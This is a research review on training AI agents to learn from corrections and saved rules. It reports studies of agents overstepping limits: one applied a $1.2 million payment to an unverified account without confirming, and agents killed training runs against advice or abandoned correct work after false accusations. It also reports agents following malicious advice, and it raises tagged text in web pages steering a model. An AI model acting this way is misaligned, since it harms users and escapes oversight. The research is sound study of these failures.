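Liang and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. One was a model trained on the same sessions to skip the conversation and write the final, successful code immediately. The other was the untrained model with similar past sessions retrieved and placed in its context. Users didn't know which model they were teaching. On the 27 unseen tasks, the results were:

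| Model | Sessions that succeeded (%) | At the first attempt (%) | After corrections (%) | First-attempt failures rescued (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.4 | 17.5 | 21.9 | 27 |
| Untrained, with past sessions retrieved | 51.9 | 27.9 | 24.0 | 33 |
| Trained on the final code | 59.4 | 41.7 | 17.8 | 31 |
| Trained on whole sessions | 66.3 | 34.8 | 31.5 | 48 |

The last column shows what share of the sessions that failed at the first attempt succeeded after corrections, which roughly measures how well each model responded to its teacher.

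The success rate rose from 39.4 to 66.3 per cent, a relative increase of 68 per cent. The paper's headline improvement of 26.9 per cent is the difference in percentage points. In successful sessions, the average number of corrections fell from 1.4 to 0.9. The abstract reports these figures as 2.4 and 1.9 because it counts every user message, including the opening instruction.

About 17 of the 27 points came from better first attempts and only 10 from corrections. Still, the share of failed first attempts that users could correct rose from 27 to 48 per cent, which is good evidence that the model became easier to correct. The improvement may be larger than it looks, because when a model gets the easy tasks right immediately, the ones left to correct are mostly hard.

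The model trained on the final code had the best first attempts but was hardly easier to correct than the untrained one. That code came from the same sessions that the other trained model learned from in full, so including the conversation in training seems to matter. However, the model trained on whole sessions also chose among eight continuations at every turn, while the final-code model wrote a single answer, so some of the advantage may come from this search.

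Retrieving past sessions raised the overall success rate, but the share of unseen tasks on which anyone succeeded fell from 81.5 to 75.0 per cent. That share rose to 88.9 per cent with either trained model. Liang and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps mainly with tasks that resemble the stored examples.

The quality of the teachers mattered too. The researchers scored users by how often they succeeded, giving more weight to difficult tasks, and replaced the names of the best ten with the label "top-user" in the training data. At test time they gave the model that label for every user. The top ten had taught only 11 of the training tasks, yet on the two robots tested, removing the labels lowered success on unseen tasks by 10.5 points. Keeping only the top users' sessions lowered it by 21.7 points. Developers with many annotators might do better to label each person's messages than to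 discard the weaker teachers' work.

Liang and colleagues also trained a model on three of the robots and tested it on the other two, which used different commands. Its success rate was 31.5 points higher than the untrained model's. That figure combines first attempts with corrections, so we can't tell how much of the gain is in teachability. On eight tasks with real robots, success rose from 54 to 75 per cent, but successful sessions took 2.9 turns on average both before and after training. A second round of data collection and training did not improve results on unseen tasks any further.

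### Why correct feedback fails

Users could not help the best model recover from about half of its failures. Vague teaching could explain some of these, but models often fail to use even good feedback. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model that could see the right answer wrote targeted feedback on each mistake without revealing the answer. The models being corrected, which included Claude 3.7, had up to ten rounds to use this feedback, but most of the improvement came in the first two to four. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models scored 15 to 25 per cent below what they could have reached by using all the feedback.

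Jiang and colleagues then had another model sort the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 never fixed. Depending on the test, it attributed between 63 and 100 per cent of them to Claude not acting on clear, accurate feedback. The researchers could not find out why. The models were no more likely to resist correction on answers they had been confident in, on familiar subjects or on problems with more steps. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

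Ordinary reinforcement learning may be part of the cause. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one attempt at each. They then told it to try again whenever it was wrong. In about 70 per cent of the cases where it failed five times in a row, it gave the same answer every time. Their explanation is that single-attempt training concentrates probability on a few answers. For example, if a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.9 and "try again" doesn't change that, it will give that answer five times running with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

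Seeing a record of a failed action can make a model more likely to repeat it, at least if the model is very small. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on tool calls that produce an error. When the models chose among four possible calls, the average probability of choosing the faulty one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after they had seen it fail. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the context, regardless of the reported result. Adding an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed about three quarters of the effect.

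These were error messages, not advice from a person, and larger models may well behave differently. But APOLLO also keeps failed commands in the context, next to any objections to them. If a small agent keeps repeating a command after its adviser has objected, the developers could try replacing the command in the context with a description before asking the adviser for a clearer message.

Current coding models have trouble with corrections. In tests by Feng and colleagues, which included GPT-6 Astra, only 15.4 per cent of failed stages passed in full after up to two corrections, a strict standard that requires everything the user has asked for so far to work. In about a fifth of cases where a model repaired a reported fault, another requirement remained unmet. Corrections still raised the share of tasks finished successfully from 51.6 to 64.1 per cent.

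### Training on one subject and testing on another

If models ignore feedback partly because their training never rewarded them for using it, adding that reward should help. The newer experiments do this with a model as the teacher, which makes it easy to produce thousands of lessons.

Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, trained Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 mathematics problems. The model had up to four turns to solve each one, with hints from a teacher that knew the answer, and was rewarded if it succeeded. They then tested it on programming problems, where the teacher could see the results of software tests. Its first attempts were about as good as the untrained model's, but it improved more with each round of feedback. A model trained on the same mathematics problems without a teacher made similar first attempts but gained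 less from feedback. Training on programming and testing on mathematics gave the same pattern.

This is the clearest evidence that a model can become easier to correct without becoming better at the task. Almost any teacher seemed good enough for training, where using a stronger model made little difference, but a stronger teacher at test time gave more useful feedback and so better results. A developer could perhaps train an agent with a cheap model as its teacher and still see the benefit when a human expert takes over that role, although Cook and colleagues did not test this with people.

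*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, from an overlapping team at Google DeepMind, used a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and more kinds of test. The researchers again trained it only on mathematics. With a teacher's feedback available during the test, it scored:

| Test with feedback | Untrained | Trained on single answers | Trained with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
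| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguistic puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Average | 31.9 | 31.9 | 38.9 |

Two thirds of the average gain comes from the linguistic puzzles. But the model trained on single answers did no better than the untrained one, so more practice at mathematics can't explain the improvement.

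The researchers also tried ten tasks with no teacher. The average score rose from 48.8 to 53.5, again mostly because of two tasks, a maze and a word-grouping puzzle, while the score for editing code fell from 21.3 to 18.7. Several of these tasks are games that give feedback after every move, such as Wordle, which shows the player which letters are right. A model that has learned to use a teacher's hints may make better use of this feedback too, so the training could help an agent even without a teacher.

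Some feedback arrives late because the user left something out. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (*Found in Conversation*, 2026) trained models to solve problems whose details came one message at a time. The teacher was the same model, given all the details in a single message. By the last turn the student had the same information, so the limit on imitating a better-informed teacher didn't apply. On mathematics, the trained models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their original single-message performance. After a few GPU-hours of further training, they also recovered most of the performance they had been losing on database queries and tool calls. Advice such as the name of a template is much like a missing detail, but this experiment didn't test corrections of mistakes.

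Results are less consistent when the feedback says only that an answer is wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that training a model with "try again" raised its success over several turns by up to 14 per cent compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. But in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same size on school mathematics and found no clear benefit over eight turns, while its single-turn answers got worse. They object that the earlier study compared a model that could see its failed answers with one that made independent attempts, and that seeing failed answers helps a model however it was trained.

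A model can learn little from "try again" except not to repeat itself, so this disagreement has limited bearing on advice that explains an error. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, one Llama model scored about 27 points higher on AIME when it was given detailed feedback than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

### Does responsiveness transfer more widely than skill?

This training seems to make a model easier to correct in subjects other than the one it practised. Practice at using hints on mathematics helped a model use hints on programming, although practice at mathematics did little for its first attempts at programming. This makes sense, since dropping an assumption that a teacher has questioned is useful in both subjects, while the steps of a proof are rarely useful for writing software. Within one kind of work, skill at the task itself also transfers well. Better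 first attempts accounted for most of the robots' improvement on unseen tasks.

Agents may show a similar split without any teacher. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes the gains from multi-turn training mainly to keeping long tasks going and recovering from errors, rather than to consistently better individual actions. It also finds that the advantage could shrink or reverse when agents had fewer turns, as one would expect if recovery takes time.

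The evidence for wide transfer comes from experiments in which the teacher was also a model, and mostly from short problems with answers that a program can check. The feedback in those experiments came right after the attempt it concerned, while an APOLLO agent may receive a message hours after its mistake, attached to a long log. Training on corrections also doesn't always make an agent easier to help. Some of the shopping agents trained on critiques needed fewer corrections afterwards but succeeded less often with them.

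APOLLO's training could plausibly improve responsiveness, because many of the actions it teaches come directly after a person's message. To test this, researchers could restore the guided and unguided models to the same half-finished episode, after the same mistake, and send both the same advice, so that neither gains from a better first attempt. The test would also be fairly quick, since an hour or two is enough to see whether an agent restarts its run and leaves it alone.

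## Do corrections saved as written rules carry over to new cases?

Software can save a correction as a written rule and add it to the context of later episodes, without changing the model's weights. This also tests more directly whether the advice applies to new tasks. If a model trained on guided episodes fails on a new task, either the advice didn't apply there or the model didn't learn it from the training. Putting the advice in an untrained model's context eliminates the second explanation, although the model may still ignore the advice.

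The simplest way to reuse corrections is to retrieve whole past conversations. When people taught robots through chat, this helped mainly with tasks similar to the stored ones. Newer systems rewrite the correction before storing it.

### From a correction to a rule

Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, describe a system that does this in five steps:

1. The software sorts each message that follows the agent's work into corrections, acceptances and new requests. It looks for words such as "wrong" or "actually", and asks a model when they don't settle the matter. One person's corrections, up to the point where they accept the work, form a chain.
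2. A model, Claude Sonnet 4, compiles each chain into short commands, leaves out irrelevant remarks and labels each command as a matter of format or content.
3. The model gives each rule a trigger by asking at what point in the episode the rule would have prevented the mistake.
4. The software merges duplicates, replaces a person's older rules with their newer ones and marks rules on which people disagree.
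5. In later episodes, the software inserts format rules before the agent starts. It inserts the other rules when the episode reaches a situation that resembles their trigger.

The system also compiles rules from the agent's own failed tool calls, without any human correction.

In an invented example, an analyst asks an agent for a summary of Acme's revenue. The agent looks up the client record, which lists Acme as an enterprise client, and reports annual figures. The analyst replies, "Use QRR for enterprise clients", meaning quarterly recurring revenue, then adds, "And put USD next to the amounts." The agent makes both changes and the analyst thanks it, which ends the chain.

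The model compiles two rules. "Write USD next to monetary amounts" is a format rule, so the agent gets it at the start of every episode. A search for similar text would probably miss it, because a question about another company's revenue looks nothing like a rule about currency symbols. "Report QRR for enterprise clients" is a content rule, triggered when the client record comes back. When the analyst asks about Beta a week later, the agent looks up Beta's record, the word "enterprise" appears, and the software adds the rule before the agent's next step. If Beta were a small business, the software should not add the rule.

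If a colleague has taught the agent to report annual figures for the same clients, the system keeps both rules and applies each person's own rule to them. For anyone else, it uses the rule supported by more corrections, or neither if there is no majority.

Triggers would also suit advice that arrives late, as it can in APOLLO. A progress log could trigger a rule about comparing the time a run needs with the time left, so that in a later episode the agent would see the rule before it had killed any runs.

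### New companies, familiar work

To test the system, Vahdat and Vaezipoor built DC-Bench, a set of 71 scenarios based on recorded runs of an agent doing financial analysis or customer support. Each scenario teaches the agent something about one company and then asks about another. The tools are simulated, so every method sees the same results. A model judge scores each answer against a list of requirements, and each score averages five runs. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent, the results were:

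| What the agent received | Compliance (%) | Average tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Facts stored by the memory tools Mem0 and Zep | 12 and 15 | 25 and 4 |
| Retrieved pieces of the old conversation | 55 | 1,705 |
| Retrieved records that link each correction to its context | 70 | 1,651 |
| The same records, plus rules from failed tool calls | 82 | 1,641 |
| Compiled rules with triggers | 95 | 159 |

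The compiled rules were less than a tenth as long as the retrieved conversation and worked far better. Five other models used as the agent scored between 93 and 97 per cent with these rules. The form of the guidance seems to matter as well as its content, since the agent, when given both raw corrections and rules written as commands, followed the commands reliably but often ignored the corrections.

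Some of the gain comes from ten scenarios in which the lesson came from the agent's failed tool calls, not from human advice. When those scenarios are excluded, retrieved conversation scores about 62 per cent and compiled rules score about 96 per cent.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor also kept the original conversation in the agent's context on 54 scenarios that did not depend on starting a new session. The conversation alone gave 69 per cent compliance, and adding the compiled rules raised this to 90. But compliance with the conversation alone was zero on the same ten scenarios about failed tool calls. If all ten were among the 54, it must have averaged about 85 per cent on the rest, so the rules can have added fewer than ten points there. A person's correction therefore seems to work fairly well while the conversation is still in context, and rules are most useful once it has gone. Vahdat and Vaezipoor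 suspect that a correction is easier to act on when it appears beside the mistake it refers to, but they have not tested this.

All of this is near transfer, since only the company changes and the work stays the same. Only three scenarios specifically test how far a correction should generalise. The compiled rules passed all three, just one more than the retrieved conversation. The agent with no memory passed one, apparently a test of whether a correction about one company is applied only to that company, which it passes automatically because it has no correction to misapply.

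Another scenario tests for negative transfer, where a saved lesson makes the agent do worse on a task it would otherwise do well. The agent passed with no memory and with compiled rules, but scored 40 per cent with retrieved conversation and zero with three intermediate versions of the system. Vahdat and Vaezipoor correctly report that compiled rules never caused a failure where the agent had succeeded without memory, but the agent fully passed only seven of the 71 scenarios without memory, so there were few chances for this to happen. Compiled rules also scored lower than two of the simpler versions in a scenario where a user's preference kept changing, with 75 per cent against 100.

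Vahdat and Vaezipoor designed the system, the benchmark and the scoring criteria, so the system may suit this test unusually well. Each version also added several features at once, so we can't tell from the results how much any one feature, such as the triggers, contributed.

### Preferences carry over better than skill

*TellOnce* found that agents often break rules they can see. It started from one developer's past corrections of coding agents and tested six models on 19 new tasks, with 29 checks of the developer's preferences. The models met 31.6 per cent of the checks with no rules and 55.0 per cent with the full list of rules in their context. Showing them only the relevant rules made no real difference (54.0 per cent). Compliance rose to 70.1 per cent when the researchers gave each rule explicit conditions and had a checker compare the agent's work with it. Some agents repeated a rule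 in their plan and then failed to follow it.

In their main test, the researchers froze the rules learned from simulated users' corrections, then gave the agents new tasks. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna broke a user's preference in 34.7 per cent of rounds, down from 99.8 per cent. Its task score hardly changed, going from 77.4 to 77.2.

They also tested feedback meant to improve the work, using SWE-Together, the benchmark of rebuilt coding sessions. After learning from 60 tasks, the agents attempted 49 new ones. The quality of their first answers, before any feedback on the new task, rose from 36.4 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Final answers, given after the simulated user commented, improved by 0.6 points for Luna and 5.4 for Sol.

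Rules about how someone wants the work done therefore seem to carry over more easily than rules that improve the work. "Put USD next to the amounts" applies to every report, while most advice about a bug applies only to that bug. APOLLO's annotators were attempting the harder task of giving advice that would improve an agent's research on other problems.

### When a rule meets the wrong case

A correct rule can still do harm if an agent applies it to a case that only looks similar. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) studied this with corrections made by software. After an agent's action fails, the system tries up to four small edits from the same starting point. If an edit improves the result, the system saves it with the condition under which it applies. For example, a database query for people aged "at least 18" might wrongly use "> 18", and the system would learn to write ">= 18"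 instead. The same change would be a mistake in a query for people "strictly above 18".

On look-alike tasks of this kind, using the memory made the outcome worse in 11.8 per cent of cases. When Pu and colleagues deleted the stored conditions, that figure rose to 34.2 per cent. Even with the conditions, corrections worked less well outside the original environment. The agent succeeded on 67.4 per cent of new requests in the same environment, such as the same database, and on 52.6 per cent in a different one.

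In another test, agents received genuine corrections, but shuffled so that they came at the wrong moments. Properly matched corrections had raised the scores of two kinds of agent by 18.5 and 8.2 points, while shuffled ones lowered each score by about a point. The benefit therefore depended on each correction's relevance to the case at hand, and extra text in the context was not enough.

Models often leave out the condition when they write the rule themselves. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out minor chores such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "go ahead, no need to check with me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. One agent wrote that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions, and that it should go ahead without asking. Of 599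 such notes, 93 per cent were broader than the user's instruction, by an average of two levels on a five-level scale.

Liang and colleagues then gave the agents simulated tasks with much higher stakes. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It raised the problem in all ten runs without the note, but applied the configuration in all ten runs with it. Across 200 tasks where the agent should have checked with the user, Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking in about 80 per cent of episodes with a note and 33 per cent with the original conversation. With neither, it did so in less than 1 per cent. Claude Fable 5 acted without asking in about 5 per cent of episodes with a note, so the problem varies greatly between models. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke this failure, so the rates don't show how often it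 happens in ordinary use.

These results point to a drawback of compiled rules. A short command is easier to obey than an old conversation, but rewriting the conversation as a command can remove the context that limits it. If the command no longer mentions that the user was talking about a to-do file, the agent might apply it to a payment. Decision Context keeps qualifiers such as "for enterprise clients" and attaches triggers to prevent this, but narrow wording may not be enough. In the confirmation experiment, notes that judges rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions almost as often as the broadest ones (79 and 86 per cent).

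The same problem appears with lessons about how to do a task. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent in a simulated science laboratory had stored the lesson that changing the state of a substance may require a lighter, a fire or an oven, which is poor advice for freezing something. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) moved coding agents' memories between different kinds of programming work and found that memories about how to check a solution could make agents overconfident, so that they ran superficial checks and missed part of the specification.

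### Why reasons help in training but not in a rule

When Vahdat and Vaezipoor added a one-sentence justification to each rule, compliance stayed the same or fell slightly with every model they tested. They think a model that knows the reason for a rule will sometimes weigh that reason and decide to override the rule. Knowing the reason might also help an agent see where the rule stops applying.

This seems to conflict with the results of Zeng and colleagues, whose agents learned more from critiques than from corrected actions alone. But those agents wrote the critiques themselves during training and saw none when they were tested. An agent with a saved rule only has to read and follow it, not understand the original mistake, because someone has already worked out what to do.

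Anthropic similarly reports that including reasons in training helped. When it worked on preventing harmful behaviour by Claude, demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and one of the methods that worked best was teaching the model to explain why some actions were better than others.

Another difference is that DC-Bench mostly measures whether an agent follows a rule, while Zeng and colleagues measured whether it completed the task. Suppose the rule is "Report QRR for enterprise clients, because they pay quarterly", and the agent meets an enterprise client that pays once a year. An agent that understands the reason might sensibly report the annual figure, but a compliance test would count that as a failure unless the scenario allowed for it. It could therefore still be worth including reasons when the main danger is applying a rule too widely, as in the queries about people's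 ages.

### Training a model to write better hints

Developers can also train the model that writes the rules. This changes the model's weights to teach it how to draw lessons, but the lessons themselves stay in the context.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, trained models on sequences of related tasks. After each task, the model rewrites a short hint to itself, which it can read during the next one. The difficulty is deciding how much credit a hint deserves, since it earns nothing when the model writes it. They solve this by giving each attempt the average reward from that point on. For a sequence of S tasks with rewards r₁ to r_S, attempt j receives

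R_j = (r_j + r_{j+1} + … + r_S) / (S − j + 1)

Training then compares this score with the average for other attempts at the same position. If a model fails the first of four tasks and succeeds at the next three, its first attempt still gets 0.75, because it may have uncovered something useful. A hint likewise gets credit from later tasks.

One type of environment was a grid with holes, where four buttons each moved the player in a different direction. The model didn't know which button did what, and the arrangement changed between environments but not between tasks in the same environment. Training an eight-billion-parameter model raised its success rate from 18 to 45 per cent on the first task and from 28 to 76 per cent on the fourth. The improvement from the first task to the fourth grew from 10 to 31 percentage points, which suggests that the model had become much better at finding out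 how the buttons worked and passing that information on to later tasks.

This model also improved in two environments it had not been trained on, a game about combining elements and a simulated computer terminal. The terminal result is weak evidence that the model's hints had improved, because it did no better on later tasks in a sequence than on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues note that those tasks had little in common, so a hint from one could do little to help with another. When the model repeated the same terminal task, its later attempts were better.

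In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) used one model to attempt a batch of tasks and a second, the writer, to read the record and write new instructions for the first. They trained the writer on some types of task, such as heating an object and putting it away, and tested it on others, such as cooling one. Trained writers beat an untrained one on most of the new types, and in some cases on a different benchmark. During training, however, Shalev and colleagues scored each set of instructions by rerunning the batch the writer had just read about, which could reward instructions that fit only those tasks. To discourage this, they rely on the writer's prompt, which asks for advice about future tasks.

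Neither project used advice from people. The rewards came from the environments, but the hints could still start from a person's correction. A model could turn "You have twenty-one hours. Leave it alone" into a hint, and developers could reward the model according to how well agents did on later tasks when given that hint. An overbroad hint such as "Never kill a training run" would then earn less reward on any task where a run had crashed.

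## What unwanted habits can training on corrections produce?

An agent that follows an overbroad written rule, such as "Never kill a training run", can do harm until somebody rewrites the rule. Training can put the same kind of mistake into a model's weights, where it is much harder to correct. For example, if a supervisor keeps correcting an agent for asking needless questions, training on those corrections may also stop it from asking the questions that matter.

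*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) trained small models from five different families, one from each, on corrections like these and measured both effects.

### An agent that asks too much

In each episode, the agent sees a one-line request, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a workspace with three items. It must either act on one item or ask one question. Each request appears in two episodes with different workspaces. For example, one workspace has a single draft addressed to Sam, which makes the request clear, and the other has two, which makes it ambiguous. The agent has to read the workspace to get both episodes right.

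Before training, four of the models asked a question on 84 to 90 per cent of the clear requests. The fifth, Phi-4, did so on about 36 per cent.

A fixed rule, rather than a person, supervised these agents. It used the intended item for each request to flag needless questions and supply the right action. Two people who judged samples of the episodes agreed closely with the rule, though one was the first author.

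To measure supervision costs, the researchers simulated an overseer with limited attention. It watches every episode after it has had to intervene, and watches less and less while the agent does well. Its burden is

B = (W + 2I) / N

where N is the number of episodes, W the number it watched and I the number in which it intervened. In one run with Phi-4, the overseer watched 61 of 200 episodes and intervened in 10, so the burden was (61 + 20) / 200, or 0.405. After training it watched 48 and intervened in 5, which gives 0.29, a fall of 28 per cent.

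The agent's mistakes, including those nobody saw, fell much further in that run, from 28 to 10. The measure also gives all mistakes equal weight, although sending the wrong draft is worse than asking a needless question.

### When a correction spreads too far

Zavattari and colleagues trained each model on the rule's corrections. To preserve the model's useful questions, they also trained it on its own replies from episodes that needed no correction. Plain imitation adjusted every layer of the network, while the alternative adjusted only the layers that seemed to control the choice between asking and acting.

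The researchers found these layers by comparing the model's internal activity just before it asked a question with that just before it acted. Pushing the activity at one layer towards the "act" pattern turned 72 to 100 per cent of the needless questions into actions, depending on the model.

To pass, a trained model had to cut interventions and burden by at least half, lose no more than 10 of about 100 needed questions, and do nearly as well as before on a general test.

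| Model | Plain imitation, all layers | Selected layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Failed all three runs, with 11 to 14 fewer needed questions | Passed all three |
| Gemma 2 2B (one run) | Passed, with 11 more needed questions | Failed, and never asked anything |
| OLMo-3 7B | Passed all three | Failed all three, with 12 to 15 fewer needed questions |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Passed two of three | Failed all three, with 51 to 92 fewer needed questions |
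| Phi-4 | Passed all three | Passed one of three |

Plain imitation also gave Qwen a new habit of asking a question again after receiving the answer, which it did in 9 to 15 of every 100 episodes.

Further tests on Gemma suggest how a correction becomes too broad. When training could adjust only three of its 26 layers, the model could not learn the corrections. With 8 to 12 adjustable layers it learned never to ask, and only with 18 did it learn when to ask. "Don't ask" is apparently easier to learn than "Don't ask if the workspace answers the question", so a model with too few adjustable layers may learn the simpler rule instead. But Qwen needed to adjust only 8 of its 36 layers to learn the full rule.

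Zavattari and colleagues wrote down in advance which method they expected to suit each model. They first guessed that adjusting selected layers would work if the internal pattern for asking differed clearly from the one produced by telling the model always or never to ask. OLMo-3 had the clearest separation, but its result was the opposite of what they predicted. They then guessed that the method would make a model stop asking some needed questions if the selected layers lay near the middle of the network. The two rules gave different predictions for Phi-4, and its first run contradicted both, because the model kept its needed questions but did not reduce the burden enough. The researchers did not propose a third rule.

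These are small models doing one-line tasks, and only five of the 13 families the researchers considered were suitable. Most of the others always asked, never asked or could not keep to the reply format. The experiment doesn't show that a correction would spread in the same way in a 30-hour research episode, but fewer interventions can clearly hide a loss. A developer will find that loss only by also testing cases where the corrected behaviour is right.

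Much larger models also ask the wrong questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests computer-using agents with simulated users, 53 per cent of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had already stated, and only 24 per cent about something the user had left out. Yet most of the models rarely asked questions on the tasks where users left out the most.

Training can also leave a model asking too few questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training with simulated users made models' questions more useful, but the models asked too few when they could choose how many to ask. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) found a similar problem with tool use. When the researchers left out the training signal from cases where a tool was necessary, the model made the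 fewest tool calls and its accuracy fell below that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

### When the fault is in the software

Zavattari and colleagues originally planned to study a different failure. In 45 to 67 per cent of episodes, three models asked a reasonable question, received an answer and then asked again. The software was not showing the agent its earlier question. Once it did, the repetition stopped in both models tested.

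Training on corrections would have been the wrong remedy because it might have taught the models never to ask a follow-up question, even when an answer left something unclear.

A guided research agent could have the same kind of fault. Suppose an annotator tells it not to kill a training run, but a summary omits the message and the agent kills the run. The annotator might object again, and the developers might train the model to be more obedient, when they should have put the message back into the context. APOLLO's annotators could check for this on their screen.

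But the same symptom can also come from the model's weights. Plain imitation made Qwen repeat its questions even though the software was already showing it the earlier ones.

### Waiting for help that will not come

If a model earns full credit for answers it reached with help, it has less incentive to learn to answer without it. *SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on university-level science questions. The model first answered alone, and if it was wrong, a larger teacher model gave it a hint and it tried again. When answers reached after a hint earned full reward, the model's average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, below the 73.9 per cent it reached through reinforcement learning with no teacher. When those answers earned a smaller reward, its accuracy was 76.2 per cent.

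A right answer after a hint earns a smaller reward, equal to the average reward of all earlier attempts in the same batch. If the model solves 60 of 100 problems on the first attempt, a right answer after one hint earns 0.6. If it then solves 20 of the remaining 40 after one hint, the average becomes (60 + 20 × 0.6) / 140, so a right answer after two hints earns about 0.51.

With full reward, the model at first improved faster at answering with help, but this did little for its unaided answers. Liu and colleagues also found that letting the teacher see the correct answer usually made the student worse, which they attribute partly to hints that revealed too much. Zeng and colleagues' informed expert, however, made students better, perhaps because the students had to write the explanation themselves instead of receiving it as a hint.

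Agents can become dependent in a similar way. *STRIDE* (2026) trained an agent on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, with a written strategy always in its context. The agent succeeded in 92.7 per cent of episodes with the strategy and 72.9 per cent without it. An agent trained without any such text reached 75.3 per cent.

One remedy is to withdraw the help gradually. In *EAPO* (2025), Song, Ma and colleagues let a model consult a larger one while it practised mathematics. At training step s, the system passed on the larger model's reply with probability 1/s, or one time in ten at step 10. The trained model averaged 64.1 per cent on three sets of competition problems when working alone, compared with 59.2 per cent for a model that had never had help.

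All of this help came from models or stored text. APOLLO's agents had no command for requesting advice and never stopped to wait for it. The trained model also did well with no adviser, so it was probably not badly dependent on advice. A model might learn the subtler habit of sleeping when it is stuck, because messages sent while an agent sleeps appear when it wakes. Nobody appears to have tested this.

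### Learning an adviser's mistakes and tastes

Agents often follow bad advice. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added plausible but wrong suggestions to tasks from six benchmarks. On a set of command-line tasks, this cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 67.4 to 36.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8's from 67.9 to 61.7 per cent. The suggestions used phrases such as "I think", and the agents were free to ignore them. When agents complied, they had usually accepted the idea without examining it.

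Some agents also restated the user's wrong idea as their own. If developers delete the user's message from such a record before training, the mistake remains in the agent's words.

APOLLO's filter gives no protection against a mistaken annotator. It drops actions that contradict the person's messages, so if the agent was right and the annotator was wrong, it will probably remove the good action and may keep the bad ones that followed. An agent can sometimes discover for itself that the advice is wrong. When Wu and colleagues gave agents a misleading suggestion and told them always to follow it, the agents still fixed 50 to 61 per cent of the software bugs in one benchmark, because they could run tests. In a research task, an agent may have to wait ten hours for evidence that the advice was bad.

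A person can also object to correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents 365 tasks in which an agent has produced a correct result and then receives a false accusation that it cannot check. The agent should keep the work and ask for evidence, but it may accept the accusation and damage the work. Training on guided episodes might encourage this, because annotators mostly write when something has gone wrong, so the records will contain few examples of an agent rightly keeping its work after an objection.

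These two studies tested how agents respond to bad messages, not what they learn from them. The closest evidence on learning comes from Zeng and colleagues, whose student models did worse after training on critiques from a poorly informed model.

An adviser's preferences are harder to detect in a model than mistakes, because work that reflects them may still score well. Fu and colleagues used only two annotators. If both liked a particular library or distrusted a certain kind of experiment, the model could have learned that preference along with the useful advice. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that a chat model can learn a simulated user's constant preference, but whether research agents learn their human advisers' preferences is untested.

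### Trusting a message too much or too little

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, had a model advise six leading models on 24 tasks, such as finding a safe download or choosing a software patch. Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71 per cent of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91 per cent, and malicious advice lowered it to about 31 per cent. Yet the agents could generally tell good advice from bad when asked to rate the suggested actions before taking them.

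Robinson and colleagues therefore added software that compares an adviser's estimated usefulness with the agent's own ability before the agent follows a suggestion. This restored performance under malicious advice to about its original level and kept most of the benefit of good advice.

The nearest evidence on how a label like APOLLO's "real user" tag affects learning comes from a toy task. In *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026), Yu, Kaushik and Thompson trained small models on paths through a grid with penalty squares. In some paths, a novice entered those squares and an expert then took over. Models trained on these paths learned to leave the penalty squares but not to avoid them, because they copied the novice's mistakes as well as the expert's recovery.

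Labels showing who was acting helped. Even when only one example in 200 was purely the expert's work, models given the "expert" label at the start found the best path about 30 per cent of the time. Without the label, they never found it. Labelling only some of the training examples made the models less dependent on the label.

The comparison with APOLLO is loose because APOLLO's tag marks a person's messages, not the agent's own actions. But a model could similarly learn to act on advice only when the tag is present, or to obey any text that carries the tag, including text copied into a web page. No study appears to have tested either possibility.

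Agents also neglect good advice. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) traced nearly all of one group of failures to agents that did not follow correct guidance. In one case, an advising model listed all five parts of a repair at step 14. The agent made some of the changes, undid one at step 56 and submitted an incomplete fix. *When Users Change Their Mind* found that capable web agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions after a user changed the request.

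### Could rewarding independence make an agent harder to supervise?

APOLLO's judge prompt favours autonomous problem-solving over following directions. Masking an example of obedience does not punish it, so the model most likely gets less practice at following messages rather than learning to resist them.

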